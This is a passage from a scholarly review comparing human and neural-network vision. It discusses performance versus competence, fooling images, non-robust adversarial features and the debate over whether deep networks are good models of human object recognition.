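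*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) generalizes this point by distinguishing competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. The distinction can also help confirm that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words but never mastered the grammar.

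Fair comparisons between people and machines should therefore allow for constraints that affect only one side. Experimenters can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Firestone presents the fooling-image experiments as a case of putting the machine's limits on people. Someone free to give any answer might describe the image AlexNet labels "crossword puzzle" as vertical bars above a swirl. People who have to choose from a few labels tend to pick "crossword puzzle", as AlexNet does. They could be confident that this is the best label available and still be sure that the picture isn't a crossword puzzle. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the same distinction for tests of AI in general, alongside evidence that a task's incidental demands can hide what a model can do.

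Some of Firestone's other examples are weaker support. To illustrate giving machines human limits, he used the retinal layer that Elsayed and colleagues put in front of their networks, but later experiments found no reliably strong gain from it. To illustrate giving people and machines tasks that suit each of them, he used a study by Ullman and colleagues of small patches cut from photographs. People's accuracy at recognising the object collapses when the patch falls below a critical size, while networks' accuracy declines gradually. When other researchers chose the patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed abruptly too.

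Firestone infers that people and networks may process features similarly, and he treats the need for different patches as a less important difference. But the patches differ because people and networks rely on different features, and the dispute over fooling images is about that difference.

The rule also does not determine which foils are fair, because random and competitive foils can give very different results even when people have the same number of options.

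Blaming performance limits can excuse any failure unless the explanation predicts what would happen without those limits. The acuity argument does predict that people could read the gradient-made static if the faint changes were visible.

Firestone accepts that some differences are deep. Kim and colleagues trained nine CNNs to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. People need six examples to learn one of these problems, but the best network was not significantly above chance on it after a million. Sharper eyesight can't explain why people did better, and neither can the choice of answers, since people and networks had the same two. Even so, researchers can misjudge what such a failure means. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that visual reasoning tasks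 may not require feedback mechanisms, contrary to earlier suggestions.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people ignore

A network may also go by real regularities in photographs that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these non-robust features. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of furriness. With two categories, let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The feature is useful if

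average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

which means that f tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed:

average of [ lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the product of the label y and a feature f(x) averages 0.2 over ordinary photographs, and the allowed changes can lower it by 0.5 on each one. The average under attack is then −0.3, so the feature helps with ordinary photographs but points to the wrong label under attack. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

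To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target label for each CIFAR-10 training photograph. They perturbed each photograph slightly until a trained network gave it the target label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that plainly shows a dog might therefore be labelled "cat" in the new training set. They trained a new network on this set alone, and it got 63.3% right on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations were almost the only thing in the training pictures that correlated with the labels, so the new network must have learned something from them that also holds for ordinary photographs.

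In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". A network could then predict the wrong label perfectly from the visible object, but doing so would ruin its score on real photographs. The new networks still did much better than guessing on them. The second column of results covers a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

| Training set | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on restricted ImageNet |
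|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, and that its knowledge had leaked into the second through the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but answered that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses a stricter standard. It argues that non-robust features are not as useful as natural ones, because if they were, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

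Dujmović and colleagues use non-robust features to explain why networks confidently label static that means nothing to people. But the relabelling experiment used perturbed photographs, so its result may not apply to static. A direct test would be to train a new network on static images with their machine labels and see whether it could label real photographs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights. Static that fools a single network might well be an adversarial bug, in which case people are not missing any feature in it. Whether the static also fools other networks offers a clue, because Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations transferred most often to the network designs that learned best from the relabelled photographs.

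People may be able to see some non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people can interpret, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In the experiments with two versions of one photograph, people leaned slightly towards the version that networks favoured, which fits this suggestion. The result also counts against Ilyas and colleagues' description of these features as "incomprehensible to humans", at least as a description of all of them.

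Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, adds that a pattern can also be an artefact, a systematic product of the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn does not change. A listener who doesn't know why will draw the wrong conclusion, but one who does can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

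Buckner's other example comes from signal processing. Adding up smooth waves to imitate a signal with a sudden jump produces an overshoot next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there. A network's non-robust features could similarly be useful for predicting labels but partly a product of the network's own processing. The relabelling experiment can't rule this out, because artefacts can carry predictive information too.

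Buckner proposes looking for artefacts by applying many different networks to the same data, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to come from the processing of any one. But researchers do not yet know which design choices produce which features, so they don't know what to vary. The 20 images that fooled ten networks pass only a weak form of this test, because networks with the same training may share artefacts.

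People can provide a more independent check. A pattern that sways human viewers as well as networks is unlikely to be an artefact of how networks process images. The lean in people's choices in the paired-photograph experiments is therefore evidence that at least some of what perturbations exploit is really in the photographs.

### Networks as models of human vision

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reject the claim that networks are good models of human object recognition, let alone the best. All three researchers behind the Bristol fooling-image experiments co-wrote the paper.

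Supporters of neural networks point out that, over large sets of images, networks predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers and colleagues object that many features vary together in such images. Faces share colours and textures as well as a shape, so a model that relied on texture could predict the responses of a brain that relied on shape. Brain-Score, a benchmark that combines many such comparisons, makes this problem worse by averaging over differences that experimenters introduced on purpose. One of its studies showed objects as photographs and as line drawings to isolate the role of shape, but the benchmark pools the results. Bowers and colleagues would prefer controlled experiments that change one property at a time.

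Firestone criticises Brain-Score for the opposite fault, noting that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score despite having a human brain. Both criticisms can be right, since a system scored on matching answers can do well with the wrong mechanism or badly with the right one. The fooling-image experiments only partly meet the standard that Bowers and colleagues set. They varied the foils and the selection of images, but none changed a single feature within an image to see whether people and networks responded alike.

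In a commentary published alongside the article, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that the failures of particular models drive progress, and that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform visual tasks and make testable predictions for any image. On this view, people's failure to predict AlexNet's labels for fooling images counts against AlexNet but not against the wider research programme. No single human experiment could refute such a programme, but it would look much weaker if many networks failed in the same way. In another commentary, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) also defend networks as a general modelling framework that researchers can extend.

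In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agree with the critics that networks often match human accuracy by using different strategies, and report that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. They expect better training data and learning algorithms to fix it. In their reply to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues say they never called for researchers to abandon networks. They object to the label "current best" and to the idea that a serious model of vision must process any image. Wichmann and Geirhos, who proposed the crocodile conjecture in 2023, take a position in between, calling networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects.

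If networks' mistakes became steadily more like people's as the networks grew larger, that would count against Linsley and Serre's view. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier show little sign of this. They show that higher accuracy has not closed the gap between networks' mistakes and people's, but they do not establish that the gap is widening.

A network would most weaken the critics' case if it predicted people's answers about fooling images as well as another person does. It would have to do so for images made to fool other networks, with plausible wrong labels among the options.
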